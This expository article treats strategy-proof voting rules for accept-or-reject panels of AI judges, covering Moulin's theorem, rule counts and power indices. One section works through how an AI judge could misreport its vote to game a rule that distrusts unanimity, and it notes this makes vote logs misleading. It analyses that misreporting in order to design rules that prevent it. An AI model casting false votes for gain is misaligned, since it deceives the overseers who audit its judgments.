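# Strategy-proof voting rules for accept-or-reject panels of AI judges

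## Accept-or-reject panels and what it means to game one

A panel of AI judges is a group of language models that vote on whether to accept or reject an item, such as an exam answer, a training example or a piece of code. Some panels instead use reward models, networks trained to score outputs. A voting rule turns the votes into a single outcome. Scholars have studied such rules for juries and assemblies since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about them in 1785. One property they study is strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can ever get an outcome it prefers by voting against its own preference. For choices between two outcomes, the economist Hervé Moulin identified every strategy-proof rule that favours neither outcome. Moulin had human voters in mind, but his result also applies to panels of models that meet certain conditions.

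### Panels in use

Grading is one common job for such a panel. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, lets a user name several models as graders. According to its manual page, UK AISI's *Model Grading*, each grader marks an answer on its own, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. The user can switch to a plurality rule, under which the most frequent grade wins. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual for a similar tool, lists four ways to combine the judges' scores: the mean, the median, the lowest score, or a majority of passes. In the manual's sample run, three judges give scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. With a pass mark of 0.7, that item would pass on the mean (0.73) but fail on the lowest score.

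Other panels filter training data. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a filter that kept a machine-written example only if every judge agreed on it. One judge kept 16,147 examples and three kept 6,438, and accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 91.02% to 92.13%. At the e-commerce company Shopify, *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used judges from three model families to find requests that a small assistant model should decline, and kept a label only if the judges all agreed. On 1,202 examples already labelled by people, four agreeing judges reached a precision (the share of their positive labels that were right) of 96.2%, against 90.5% for the best single judge. The four judges together cost about twenty times as much as the cheapest one.

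Code review is a third use. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) used committees of one to six models to approve or reject database queries written by other models. A committee accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Ullah and Serwadda preferred unanimity to a majority vote because accepting a wrong query can silently corrupt later work, whereas rejecting a good one only sends it to a human reviewer. They also worried that a majority vote could amplify a bias the judges share.

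### Terms

Suppose a panel of five judges votes on one database query. Each judge is a model that reads the query and votes accept or reject. The panel then returns a single verdict, which is also accept or reject. Each judge prefers, or wants, one of the two verdicts, which means only that it would choose that verdict if the decision were its alone. The theory does not depend on whether a language model wants anything in a richer sense.

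A profile is the full list of the judges' preferences on one item, for instance (accept, accept, reject, accept, reject). The list of their votes is also called a profile, and the two lists are the same when every judge votes honestly. A rule is a function that assigns a verdict to every profile of votes. Five judges can produce 32 profiles of votes, and a rule can assign either verdict to each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that accepts an item exactly when judges 2 and 5 disagree.

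Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, formally define the properties that narrow the set of candidate rules. Write R for the profile of preferences and f(R) for the verdict when everyone votes honestly. The rule f is strategy-proof if, for every profile R, no judge can get a verdict it prefers to f(R) by switching its own vote while the others keep theirs. Since this must hold for every profile, a judge does not need to guess how its colleagues will vote. The rule "judge 1 decides" is not very attractive, but it is strategy-proof, because judge 1 only loses by voting against its preference and the other four judges cannot change the verdict.

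A rule is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the verdict. Simple majority among five voters is neutral, since a query accepted by three votes to two would be rejected by three to two after the reversal. Ullah and Serwadda's unanimous committee is deliberately not neutral. It rejects a query that gets four votes to accept and one to reject, and it still rejects the query when every vote is reversed.

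A rule is anonymous if its outcome depends only on the number of votes on each side. Majority rule is anonymous, while the rule "judge 1 decides" is neutral but not anonymous.

Lastly, a rule is monotone if extra votes for a verdict never turn the outcome against it. If three votes are enough to get the query accepted, a fourth must not get it rejected. Pacuit's (2012) lecture slides on voting theory, *PHIL 308S*, describe the same property for elections, where more support should not leave a candidate worse off.

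With two verdicts, and judges that are never indifferent between them, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is monotone. Suppose that a judge wants accept and gains by voting reject. Then, with the other votes held fixed, the verdict is accept if the judge votes reject and reject if it votes accept. An extra vote for accept therefore changes the verdict from accept to reject, so the rule is not monotone. Conversely, suppose that some extra votes for accept change the verdict from accept to reject. If those votes are added one at a time, at some step a single vote changes the verdict from accept to reject. If the judge casting that vote wants accept, it does better by voting reject. The same argument works with the two verdicts exchanged. In discussing May's theorem, the classic result on majority rule, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou mention that the theorem's condition of positive responsiveness,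 a form of monotonicity, reduces to strategy-proofness when no voter is indifferent.

### A rule that rewards a false vote

A designer who is trying to be careful can easily write a rule that fails this test. For example, five judges might decide by majority, except that a unanimous accept becomes a reject because the designer distrusts perfect agreement.

Distrust of unanimous votes has some basis. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and all nine gave the same label on 319 of them. They were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of similar individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. In medical question answering, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) identifies unanimous votes as where errors in the models' shared training data produce confident mistakes. The suspicion is also much older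 than AI. *Too good to be true* (2016) describes a Talmudic rule under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, unanimously found him guilty. It also defends the suspicion statistically, with the example of witnesses who pick a suspect out of a line-up. If only one line-up in ten thousand has a flaw that steers everyone to the suspect, agreement among ten witnesses is weaker evidence of guilt than agreement among three, because so much agreement makes the flaw a more likely explanation.

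So a designer might well adopt the rule. It differs from simple majority in one place:

| Votes to accept, out of five | Simple majority | Majority with suspicious unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 2 | reject | reject |
| 3 | accept | accept |
| 4 | accept | accept |
| 5 | accept | reject |

Suppose all five judges prefer accept. If they vote honestly, the count is five and the verdict is reject. If one of them votes reject instead, the count falls to four and the verdict is accept. That judge gets the verdict it prefers by voting against it, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Any of the five could do this, and two could do it at once, since a count of three also gives accept. But if three do it, the count falls to two and the verdict is reject again, so each judge has to guess how the others will vote.

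A judge that favors rejecting can also game the rule. Suppose four judges favor accepting and the fifth favors rejecting. If all five vote honestly, the count is four to one and the panel accepts. If the fifth judge votes accept instead, the count rises to five and the panel rejects.

Both manoeuvres exploit the step in the table from four votes to five, where one more vote for accept turns an accept into a reject. Also turning a unanimous reject into an accept would make the rule neutral as well as anonymous, but it would not fix this problem. If five judges all wanted accept, any one of them could still secure it by voting reject while the others voted accept. The worry about unanimity may call for a different remedy, such as further evidence. The method in *Unanimously Wrong* checks whether the models' written reasons support one another and searches for evidence against the answer they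 agree on, rather than simply reversing the vote.

Simple majority cannot be gamed this way. If a judge prefers accept and three or four of the other four judges vote accept, the query passes whatever this judge does, and if none or one of them votes accept, it fails. The judge is pivotal, meaning that its vote decides the verdict, only when the others split two against two. An accept vote then gives accept and a reject vote gives reject, so voting reject never helps this judge. The same reasoning applies to a judge that prefers reject, with the sides exchanged.

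### Error, bias and misreporting

A judge can be unreliable through error, bias or misreporting, and strategy-proofness rules out only misreporting for gain. Suppose a query counts some customers twice and should be rejected. One judge makes an error: it overlooks the duplicates, so it prefers accept and votes accept. Another is biased towards tidy, well-formatted code, whatever the code does, so it also prefers accept and votes accept. Both have voted for the outcome they prefer. A third judge also prefers accept, but it sits on the panel that rejects a query when all five judges vote accept. It expects the other four to vote accept, so it misreports its preference and votes reject to get the query through.

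The distinction matters because error and bias are common in AI panels, and a strategy-proof rule corrects neither. In Kohli's experiment, there were 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, observe that judges may agree because they all favor long, fluent or nicely formatted text, and that the judges' outputs alone cannot show whether this bias or real quality explains the agreement. They deliberately vary such surface features and choose weights for the judges that make the combined result less sensitive to them. This raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on tasks with binary or preference judgments. The method improves the evidence that goes into a verdict but does not address whether a judge could gain from a false vote.

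A misreport can still lead to the right verdict. If the query is correct and all five judges want to accept it, a judge that votes reject under the suspicious rule saves it from rejection. But the misreport makes the voting record misleading. UK AISI's software stores each grader's vote next to the final grade, and anyone who used such a log to find out which judges are too strict would draw the wrong conclusion about this one.

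*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for models as voters, likewise treats manipulation as a change of ballot by a single voter that improves the outcome for that voter. It allows that a model may vote sincerely even when manipulation would get it a better outcome. Strategy-proofness is a property of the voting rule. It means that no voter has an opportunity to manipulate, regardless of whether a given model would have noticed one.

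### What the guarantee assumes

The definition of strategy-proofness has several assumptions built into it, and a real panel can break each of them.

The panel must have exactly two possible verdicts. Some AI judges have more options. Those in Xie and colleagues' filter either call a request solvable or choose one of four reasons for declining it, and Microsoft's judges score on a five-point scale by default. Preventing manipulation is much harder with three or more possible outcomes because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule that can yield that many is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship.

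Each judge must also have a fixed preference between the two verdicts, one that would not change if it learned what the others know. Jurors often lack this, which can reverse the assessment of a rule. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, study jurors who each hold a private signal, a piece of evidence pointing to guilt or innocence, and who are readier to convict than the lawmaker is. In their example, nine jurors would want a conviction given three signals of guilt, but the lawmaker wants five. Suppose the court convicts on five or more votes. A juror whose signal points to innocence affects the result only if exactly four others vote to convict, and if those four are honest, there is already more evidence of guilt than the juror requires. So the juror votes to convict, against the signal. If the court instead acquits when the vote to convict is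 unanimous, the juror's vote also matters when the other eight all vote to convict. A false ninth vote would then free a defendant whom the juror now believes guilty. This makes lying less attractive, and Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the lawmaker's best rule convicts only when neither too few nor too many jurors vote to convict.

That is close to the suspicious rule that five judges with fixed preferences could easily game. The two results are compatible. Kattwinkel and Winter's jurors want whatever the combined evidence supports, and honesty is best for them assuming the others are honest too. A strategy-proof rule has to make an honest vote at least as good as any other for judges with fixed preferences, however the others vote.

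A judge's preferences must depend only on the verdict for the current item, though they can be strong. Ullah and Serwadda ran their committees both with and without the model that had written the query. Even a model that always prefers to have its own query accepted cannot gain from a false vote under majority rule. A reward for agreeing with the other judges would violate this condition, because a judge might then vote against its preferred verdict to collect the reward, even when its vote doesn't change the outcome.

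Finally, the panel must be fixed, with the same judges and the same rule however the judges vote. Software does not always ensure this. Suppose five judges would split three to two for accept, but one of the three fails to return a usable answer. Microsoft's tool drops that judge and applies the rule to the remaining four. They are tied, so under the tool's majority setting the mean of their scores decides the outcome. UK AISI's tool still requires three votes out of five, and because each side has only two, it leaves the item without a grade.

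## Moulin's theorem: the neutral, strategy-proof rules and their winning coalitions

For a panel of five, simple majority and "judge 1 decides" are both neutral and strategy-proof. Hervé Moulin showed in *The Strategy of Social Choice* (1983) that the neutral, strategy-proof rules are exactly the M-winning coalition rules. According to Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, he drew on Fishburn and Gehrlein's *Collective rationality versus distribution of power for binary social choice functions* (1977).

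An M-winning coalition rule starts from a list of groups of judges. The panel accepts if every member of some listed group votes accept, and rejects if every member of some listed group votes reject. Most lists do not give a usable rule, because the same votes may meet both conditions or neither. Moulin found the condition that a list must satisfy to give exactly one verdict for every possible set of votes.

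### Lists that work and lists that fail

A winning coalition is a set of judges whose shared vote decides the outcome, even if every other judge votes the other way. Under simple majority with five judges, every set of three or more is a winning coalition. A winning coalition is minimal if it stops winning when any member leaves. In this example, the minimal winning coalitions are the ten sets of three. They determine the whole rule, since a set wins if and only if it contains one of them.

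A designer could also list some coalitions and let any of them settle the verdict when its members agree. Suppose a panel has four judges and the list is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If judges 1 and 2 vote accept while judges 3 and 4 vote reject, the list gives both verdicts. The list {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} avoids that problem, because any two of its coalitions share judge 1. But if judge 1 votes accept and the other three vote reject, every listed coalition is split and there is no verdict. Adding {2, 3, 4} to the list lets those three judges settle it.

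Moulin's property rules out both failures. A list has the property if, for every set S of judges, S contains a listed coalition exactly when S shares a member with every listed coalition:

S ⊇ C for some listed C  ⇔  S ∩ C′ ≠ ∅ for every listed C′

The left-to-right direction prevents contradictions. Each listed coalition contains itself, so it must share a member with every other listed coalition, and two coalitions that share a member cannot unanimously back opposite verdicts. The right-to-left direction prevents gaps, which are votes where no listed coalition is unanimous. The list {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} fails this direction because {2, 3, 4} shares a member with each coalition but contains none of them.

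The ten sets of three pass the test because a set S of judges contains one of them exactly when it overlaps all of them. If S has three or more of the five judges, it contains a set of three and overlaps all the others. If S has two or fewer, it contains no set of three, and at least three judges are outside S, so some set of three does not overlap it.

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou also require that no listed coalition contain another, which only removes redundant entries. They call a list that meets both requirements an M-winning coalition set.

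### From a rule to its list

The proof starts with any strategy-proof and neutral rule. As shown earlier, the rule must be monotone, because otherwise some judge could get a better outcome by lying.

Let W be the collection of all sets S for which the panel accepts when the members of S vote accept and everyone else votes reject. Monotonicity means that if S is in W, every set that contains S is in W too.

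This step does not use neutrality, so it describes a broader class of rules. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) explain in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* that, when voters are never indifferent, any nonempty collection of coalitions that is closed under adding voters to a coalition gives a strategy-proof rule, and every strategy-proof rule with two possible outcomes arises this way. They credit the result for finite groups of voters to Larsson and Svensson. Ullah and Serwadda's unanimous committee belongs to this broader class, because its W contains only the full committee.

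Neutrality restricts the class to rules where, for every set S of judges, exactly one of S and its complement (the judges outside S) is in W. Suppose S is in W, so the panel accepts when exactly the members of S vote accept. If every vote is reversed, exactly the judges outside S vote accept, and neutrality requires the panel to reject. So S gets its way on either verdict, and its complement is not in W. Suppose instead that S is not in W. Then the panel rejects when exactly the members of S vote accept. If every vote is reversed, the panel must accept, so the complement of S is in W.

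The empty set and the full panel are one such pair. If the empty set won, monotonicity would make the full panel win too, but only one of the pair can win, so it must be the full panel. Therefore no neutral, strategy-proof rule can overturn a unanimous vote, even if its designer distrusts perfect agreement.

Let the list consist of the minimal winning coalitions. Every winning set contains at least one of them, because one can remove members until any further removal would make the set lose. It remains to check Moulin's property for an arbitrary set S:

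- Suppose S contains a listed coalition. Then S wins, by monotonicity. If S shared no member with some other listed coalition, that coalition would lie inside the complement of S, and the complement would win too. Since only one of them can win, S must share a member with every listed coalition.
- Suppose S contains no listed coalition. Then S loses and its complement wins, so the complement contains a listed coalition. That coalition shares no member with S.

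So S contains a listed coalition exactly when it shares at least one judge with every listed coalition. The list also reproduces the original rule. The judges who voted for that rule's verdict form a winning set, and this set contains a listed coalition, so all of that coalition's members voted for the verdict.

### From a list back to a rule

For the converse, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou show that any list with Moulin's property always gives exactly one verdict. Their proof considers the set A of judges who vote accept. If A shares a member with every listed coalition, then A contains a listed coalition, and the panel accepts. If A shares no member with some listed coalition, everyone in that coalition votes reject, and the panel rejects. Both verdicts cannot arise at once, because that would require two listed coalitions with no member in common.

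The rule is neutral because reversing every vote turns a coalition that agreed on accept into one that agrees on reject.

The rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose a judge wants reject and votes reject, but the panel accepts. Then every member of some listed coalition voted accept. The judge is not in that coalition, so the panel would still accept if the judge changed its vote. The same argument works with accept and reject swapped, which completes the proof.

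Neither condition in the theorem is redundant. The unanimous committee is strategy-proof but not neutral. A rule that follows the majority except when the judges are unanimous, and then does the opposite of what they voted for, is neutral but not strategy-proof.

### Checking a list

Testing Moulin's property directly means comparing every set of judges with every listed coalition. *Experimental algorithms for the dualization problem* (2025) gives a simpler test, stated in terms of Boolean functions. In terms of judges, the list has the property if and only if every two listed coalitions share a judge and exactly half of all sets of judges contain at least one listed coalition.

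Counting the winning sets is enough because, when every two listed coalitions overlap, a set and its complement cannot both contain one. At most one set in each complementary pair can therefore win, so if half of all sets win, exactly one wins in every pair.

Four judges form 16 sets, and a valid list must make eight of them winning. The faulty list {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} makes only seven winning, which are the sets that contain judge 1 and at least one other judge. It misses {2, 3, 4}. A list of all four sets of three judges makes only five winning, because it leaves every split of two against two undecided.

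The test is most useful when a list of coalitions has no obvious pattern. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give an example with eight voters and 15 coalitions of three to five members, which they verify case by case in an appendix. A computer could verify it by checking all 256 sets of voters.

### Three and four judges

Three judges form eight sets, which make four complementary pairs. The full panel wins and the empty set loses, which leaves three pairs, each with one judge against the other two. If some judge wins alone, every set that contains that judge wins and every other set loses, so that judge is a dictator. This gives three rules, one for each judge. If no judge wins alone, every set of two wins, which is simple majority. There are therefore four rules for three judges.

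Four judges have 12 neutral, strategy-proof rules. Four of these are again dictatorships, in which one judge wins alone. If no judge wins alone, every set of three wins, and only the two-two splits remain: {1, 2} against {3, 4}, {1, 3} against {2, 4}, and {1, 4} against {2, 3}. A designer can pick the winner of each split freely, because adding a judge to any pair gives a set of three, which wins anyway. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 further rules, of two types.

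In four of them, the winning pairs all come from one group of three judges, such as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The rule is then a majority vote among those three, and the remaining judge has no influence.

In the other four, the winning pairs all share a judge, as in {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Judge 1 then wins with any one ally, and the other three win only if they all agree. In *The Theory of Social Choice*, Fishburn (1973) describes the same rule as a simple majority in which voter 1 breaks ties. A designer can also build it from two three-way majorities, by taking the majority among judges 1, 3 and 4 and then the majority among that result, judge 1's vote and judge 2's vote. Fishburn proves a more general result for voters who may abstain. Any monotone, neutral rule that ties only when everyone abstains can be written as a hierarchy of simple majorities, in which the results of lower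 councils serve as votes in higher ones.

None of the 12 rules is anonymous. An anonymous rule's verdict depends only on how many judges vote each way. In a two-two split, reversing every vote leaves those counts unchanged, so an anonymous rule would give the same verdict, but a neutral rule must give the opposite one.

### Five judges

The count rises to 81 for five judges, but many of these rules ignore at least one judge. *Number of self-dual monotonic Boolean functions on n variables* (Knuth, 2005) counts only the rules in which every judge matters, meaning that each judge's vote can change the verdict in at least one profile. There is 1 such rule for one judge, 0 for two, 1 for three, 4 for four and 46 for five. The full count is the sum of these numbers over every possible set of judges who matter. For five judges, this gives 5 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 1 + 5 × 4 + 1 × 46 = 81.

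The 46 rules fall into four types, which Knuth's *Number of nonisomorphic self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables* (2005) expresses as majorities in which some judges have several votes. In terms of who can win with whom, the 81 rules are:

| Rule for five judges | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| One judge decides | 5 |
| A majority of three chosen judges decides | 10 |
| Four judges count, and one of them wins with any ally among the other three | 20 |
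| A majority of all five decides | 1 |
| One judge wins with any ally, and otherwise the other four must agree | 5 |
| Two senior judges decide if they agree, and otherwise a majority of the other three decides | 10 |
| A lead judge wins with either of two deputies or with both of the remaining judges, and otherwise loses | 30 |

The versions differ only in which judge has which role. The last type has 30 versions because there are five choices for the lead judge and then six for the pair of deputies. In the type with two senior judges, either senior judge can outvote the other with the support of two of the remaining three. The majority of all five is the only type that treats every judge alike.

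### The same rules under other names

Several fields have studied these rules independently. Game theorists study them as simple games, in which some coalitions win and a winning coalition still wins when players join it. A game is proper if a coalition and its complement never both win, and strong if they never both lose. A game with both properties is constant-sum. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou report that Moulin left the link between such games and his lists as an exercise.

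Authors define "strong" differently. In *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009), it means only that a coalition and its complement never both lose. If a coalition counts as winning when its accept votes are enough to accept an item, a panel that accepts whenever at least one judge votes accept is strong in this sense. But the rule is not neutral, because one judge against four can secure acceptance but not rejection. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou's 2024 preprint uses "strong simple game" for a game in which exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins, which matches Moulin's rules. The published version (2026) calls this a constant-sum simple game and uses "strong" in the 2009 paper's sense.

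The condition can also be stated in terms of duality. In the dual of a game, a coalition wins if its complement loses in the original game, so the dual's winning coalitions are those that can block everyone else from winning in the original. *The topology of simple games* (2025) states the standard result that a game is constant-sum exactly when it equals its own dual.

However, one of the paper's examples fails this test. It has six players, and its minimal winning coalitions are players 1 and 2 together, and either of them with any three of players 3 to 6. The paper calls the game self-dual because the players outside each of these coalitions cannot win. That shows only that the game is proper. If players 1, 3 and 4 face players 2, 5 and 6, neither side wins. Also, only 26 of the 64 coalitions win, while a self-dual game would have 32 winning coalitions.

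Logicians and computer scientists write accept as 1 and reject as 0, which makes a rule a Boolean function f of n variables. Neutrality is then the equation f(1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ) = 1 − f(x₁, …, xₙ), and a function that satisfies it is called self-dual. Fishburn mainly calls the condition "duality" and mentions "neutrality" as an alternative.

In combinatorics, a maximal intersecting family is a collection of sets in which every two sets share an element and to which no other set can be added without breaking that condition. The winning coalitions of one of Moulin's rules form such a family, because any two of them overlap and each set outside the family has its complement inside, so adding it would create two sets with nothing in common. Pawelski and Szepietowski (2025), in *Counting Self-Dual Monotone Boolean Functions*, also prove the converse, that a maximal intersecting family contains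 either A or its complement for every set A. If A overlaps every member of the family, then A belongs to it, since otherwise A could be added. If A misses some member B, then B lies inside the complement of A, so the complement overlaps every set that B overlaps and therefore belongs to the family.

The main terms correspond as follows:

| Voting | Simple games | Boolean functions | Families of sets |
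|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Player | Variable | Element |
| Monotone | Adding players never hurts a winning coalition | Monotone | Closed under adding elements |
| Neutral | Proper and strong | Self-dual | Exactly one of each set and its complement |
| M-winning coalition rule | Constant-sum simple game | Self-dual monotone function | Maximal intersecting family |

The OEIS, an encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists further names in *Number of self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*, including "nondominated coteries", a term from distributed computing. These translations let a panel designer use results from any of the fields, including the counts.

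### How many rules there are

For five judges, only 81 of the 4.3 billion possible rules are both neutral and strategy-proof. A neutral rule is determined by its verdicts on one profile from each of the 16 opposite pairs, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules are neutral. There are 7,581 strategy-proof rules, including two that ignore the votes, one that always accepts and one that always rejects.

Pawelski and Szepietowski give the following counts. In the middle column, two rules count as the same if they differ only in which judge has which role.

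| Judges | Types of rule | Neutral, strategy-proof rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 81 |
| 6 | 30 | 2,646 |
| 7 | 716 | 1,422,564 |
| 8 | 6,001,501 | 229,809,982,112 |
| 9 | not given | 423,295,099,074,735,261,880 |

Accounts differ on who found the first values. Pawelski and Szepietowski date the first attempt to 1968, when Riviere found the values for up to five judges. *Counting families of mutually intersecting sets* (Brouwer, Mills and colleagues, 2013) credits G. A. Jensen with finding the values for up to six in 1966. Brouwer and Verbeek added the value for seven in 1972, and Mills and Mills added the value for eight in the late 1970s.

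Mills and Mills used a method similar to the argument for four judges above. They went through every consistent choice of winning coalitions with at most three members and counted the four-four splits that each choice left open. A choice that leaves k splits open accounts for 2ᵏ rules, and adding these numbers gives the total.

Brouwer and colleagues published the count for nine judges, about 4.2 × 10²⁰. They sorted the possible minimal winning coalitions of up to three judges into 15,952 patterns and counted the ways to complete each one. The pattern with no such coalitions accounts for about 87% of the rules. Under these rules, six votes are always enough to win, and only the verdicts for five-four splits vary from rule to rule. Most of Moulin's rules for nine judges are therefore fairly close to simple majority, although many settle the five-four splits without any evident regularity.

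Pawelski and Szepietowski used new algorithms to confirm the figure for nine judges. The fastest took 76 seconds and needed almost no preparation. They were also the first to compute the number of types for eight judges.

The count for ten judges still appears to be unknown. Pawelski and Szepietowski describe it as unknown, and *A gap theorem for non-trivial maximal intersecting families* (July 2026) still cites Brouwer and colleagues for the exact values. A Dedekind number is the number of monotone Boolean functions of a given number of variables. Pawelski and Szepietowski prove that the count for ten judges lies between the Dedekind number for eight variables, about 5.6 × 10²², and the one for nine variables, about 2.9 × 10⁴¹ (Cook, 2023, *The 10th Dedekind number*).

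Other results in the same papers give a much narrower range. For the lower bound, suppose any six of the ten judges win. The panel can split five against five in 126 ways, and a designer can choose the winner of each split freely, so there are at least 2¹²⁶, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷, rules. This argument is a special case of one by Brouwer and colleagues. For the upper bound, a second inequality by Pawelski and Szepietowski gives roughly half the larger Dedekind number, or about 1.4 × 10⁴¹.

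## Majority, weighted votes and other rules in the class

The neutral, strategy-proof rules divide power among the judges very differently, ranging from dictatorship to simple majority. A designer who wants every judge to count equally can also require anonymity, which leaves at most one rule.

### What anonymity leaves

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. His theorem allows abstentions and ties. Without them, the proof is short. Under an anonymous rule, whether a set of judges wins depends only on its size. Suppose that two judges out of five could win. Every set of three contains a set of two, so by monotonicity every set of three would also win. But under a neutral rule, two judges and the other three cannot both win. So sets of two lose and sets of three win, which is simple majority. The same argument shows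 that the larger side wins on any panel with an odd number of judges.

No rule in the class is both anonymous and neutral on an even panel, because every equal split creates the same conflict between the two conditions as a two-two split on a four-judge panel. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, draw the same conclusion from May's theorem. A panel of four, six or eight judges must therefore treat the judges unequally, treat the verdicts unequally, or sometimes return no verdict.

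### Weighted votes and power

A panel can make some judges count more than others by giving them different weights. It adds up the weights on each side and returns the verdict that has more than half of the total. This rule is strategy-proof because a judge's vote only adds weight to the side it votes for. It is also neutral if no split of the judges divides the weight exactly in half. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 don't meet this condition, because the first judge can tie with the other two. Whole-number weights with an odd total always meet it.

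However, a judge's weight is a poor guide to its power over the verdict. Suppose a designer gives two strong models a weight of 49 each and a small model a weight of 3. The total is 101, so a verdict needs 51. Any two judges reach that together, and none reaches it alone, so the rule is simple majority and the small model has as much power as each of the others.

Two standard indices measure a judge's power directly. The Banzhaf index is the probability that the judge is pivotal when every other judge votes by tossing a fair coin. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that the judge turns a losing coalition into a winning one when judges join the coalition one at a time in random order. Exactly one judge does this in each order, so a panel's Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1, while its Banzhaf indices need not.

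Both indices look at the sets S of other judges that lose on their own but win once judge i joins. With n judges, the formulas are:

Banzhaf: βᵢ = (number of such sets S) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Shapley–Shubik: φᵢ = sum over such sets S of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Dhar and colleagues calculate both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for the four-judge rule in which judge 1 wins with any one ally and the other three win only together. Weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 describe this rule. The other three judges can split in eight ways, and judge 1 is pivotal in the six where they disagree, so its Banzhaf index is 6/8, or 3/4. Judge 2 is pivotal only when judges 3 and 4 both vote against judge 1, which happens in two of the eight cases, so its index is 2/8, or 1/4. For the Shapley–Shubik index, judge 1 completes a winning coalition if it joins second or third, which happens in half of all orders, so its index is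 1/2. The other judges share the remaining half equally and get 1/6 each. By either measure, judge 1 has three times the power of any other judge, although it has only twice the weight.

Weights can describe all seven types of rule for five judges. The table gives one possible set of weights for each type and the resulting indices.

| Rule for five judges | Weights | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
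| One judge decides | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Majority of three chosen judges | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Four judges count, one wins with any ally among them | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |
| Majority of all five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3/8 each | 1/5 each |
| One judge wins with any ally | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7/8, then 1/8 each | 3/5, then 1/10 each |
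| Two senior judges, then a majority of the other three | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/10, 3/10, 2/15, 2/15, 2/15 |
| Lead judge, two deputies, two others | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 2/5, 7/30, 7/30, 1/15, 1/15 |

In the fifth row, tripling one judge's weight makes it pivotal seven times as often as any other judge. A designer who trusts one model three times as much as each of the others may not have intended to give it that much influence.

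The indices depend only on the voting rule. The Banzhaf index assumes that each judge votes by an independent coin toss. Real judges read the same item and often agree, so a judge is usually pivotal less often than its index suggests.

### Majority of majorities

Nine judges can be split into three groups of three, for example with one group from each of three model families. Each group takes a majority vote, and the majority of the three group results is the verdict. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) treats this rule as a small model of representative democracy, with counties in place of groups.

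The rule is neutral and strategy-proof because each stage is a majority vote. A minimal winning coalition consists of two judges from each of two groups, so four judges can outvote five. There are 27 such coalitions. The rule is not anonymous. If judges 1 to 5 vote accept and judges 6 to 9 vote reject, accept wins in the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so the panel accepts. If judges 5 and 9 then exchange votes, the count is still five to four for accept, but reject wins in the second and third groups, so the panel rejects.

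No weights can describe this rule. Swapping judges 2 and 7 between the winning coalitions {1, 2, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 7, 8} gives {1, 4, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 5, 8}, which both lose because each has a majority in the middle group only. If the rule had weights, each winning coalition would weigh more than half of the panel's total and each losing coalition less than half. The two winning coalitions together would then weigh more than the whole panel, and the two losing coalitions together would weigh less. This is impossible because the swap does not change the combined weight.

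This idea extends to a general test of whether a rule has weights. A rule is trade robust if winning coalitions can never all become losing by exchanging members, however many coalitions take part and even if some appear more than once. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou credit Taylor and Zwicker with the theorem that a rule has weights exactly when it is trade robust. A single trade that turns every participating coalition from winning to losing therefore proves that the rule has no weights.

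Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou apply the test to their irregular example, which has eight voters and 15 minimal winning coalitions. Voters 2 and 3 win with any one of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Voters 2 and 7 win with any one of 1, 5 and 6, and voters 1 and 3 win with any two of 5, 6 and 7. The other four minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4, 7}, {2, 4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5, 6, 8}.

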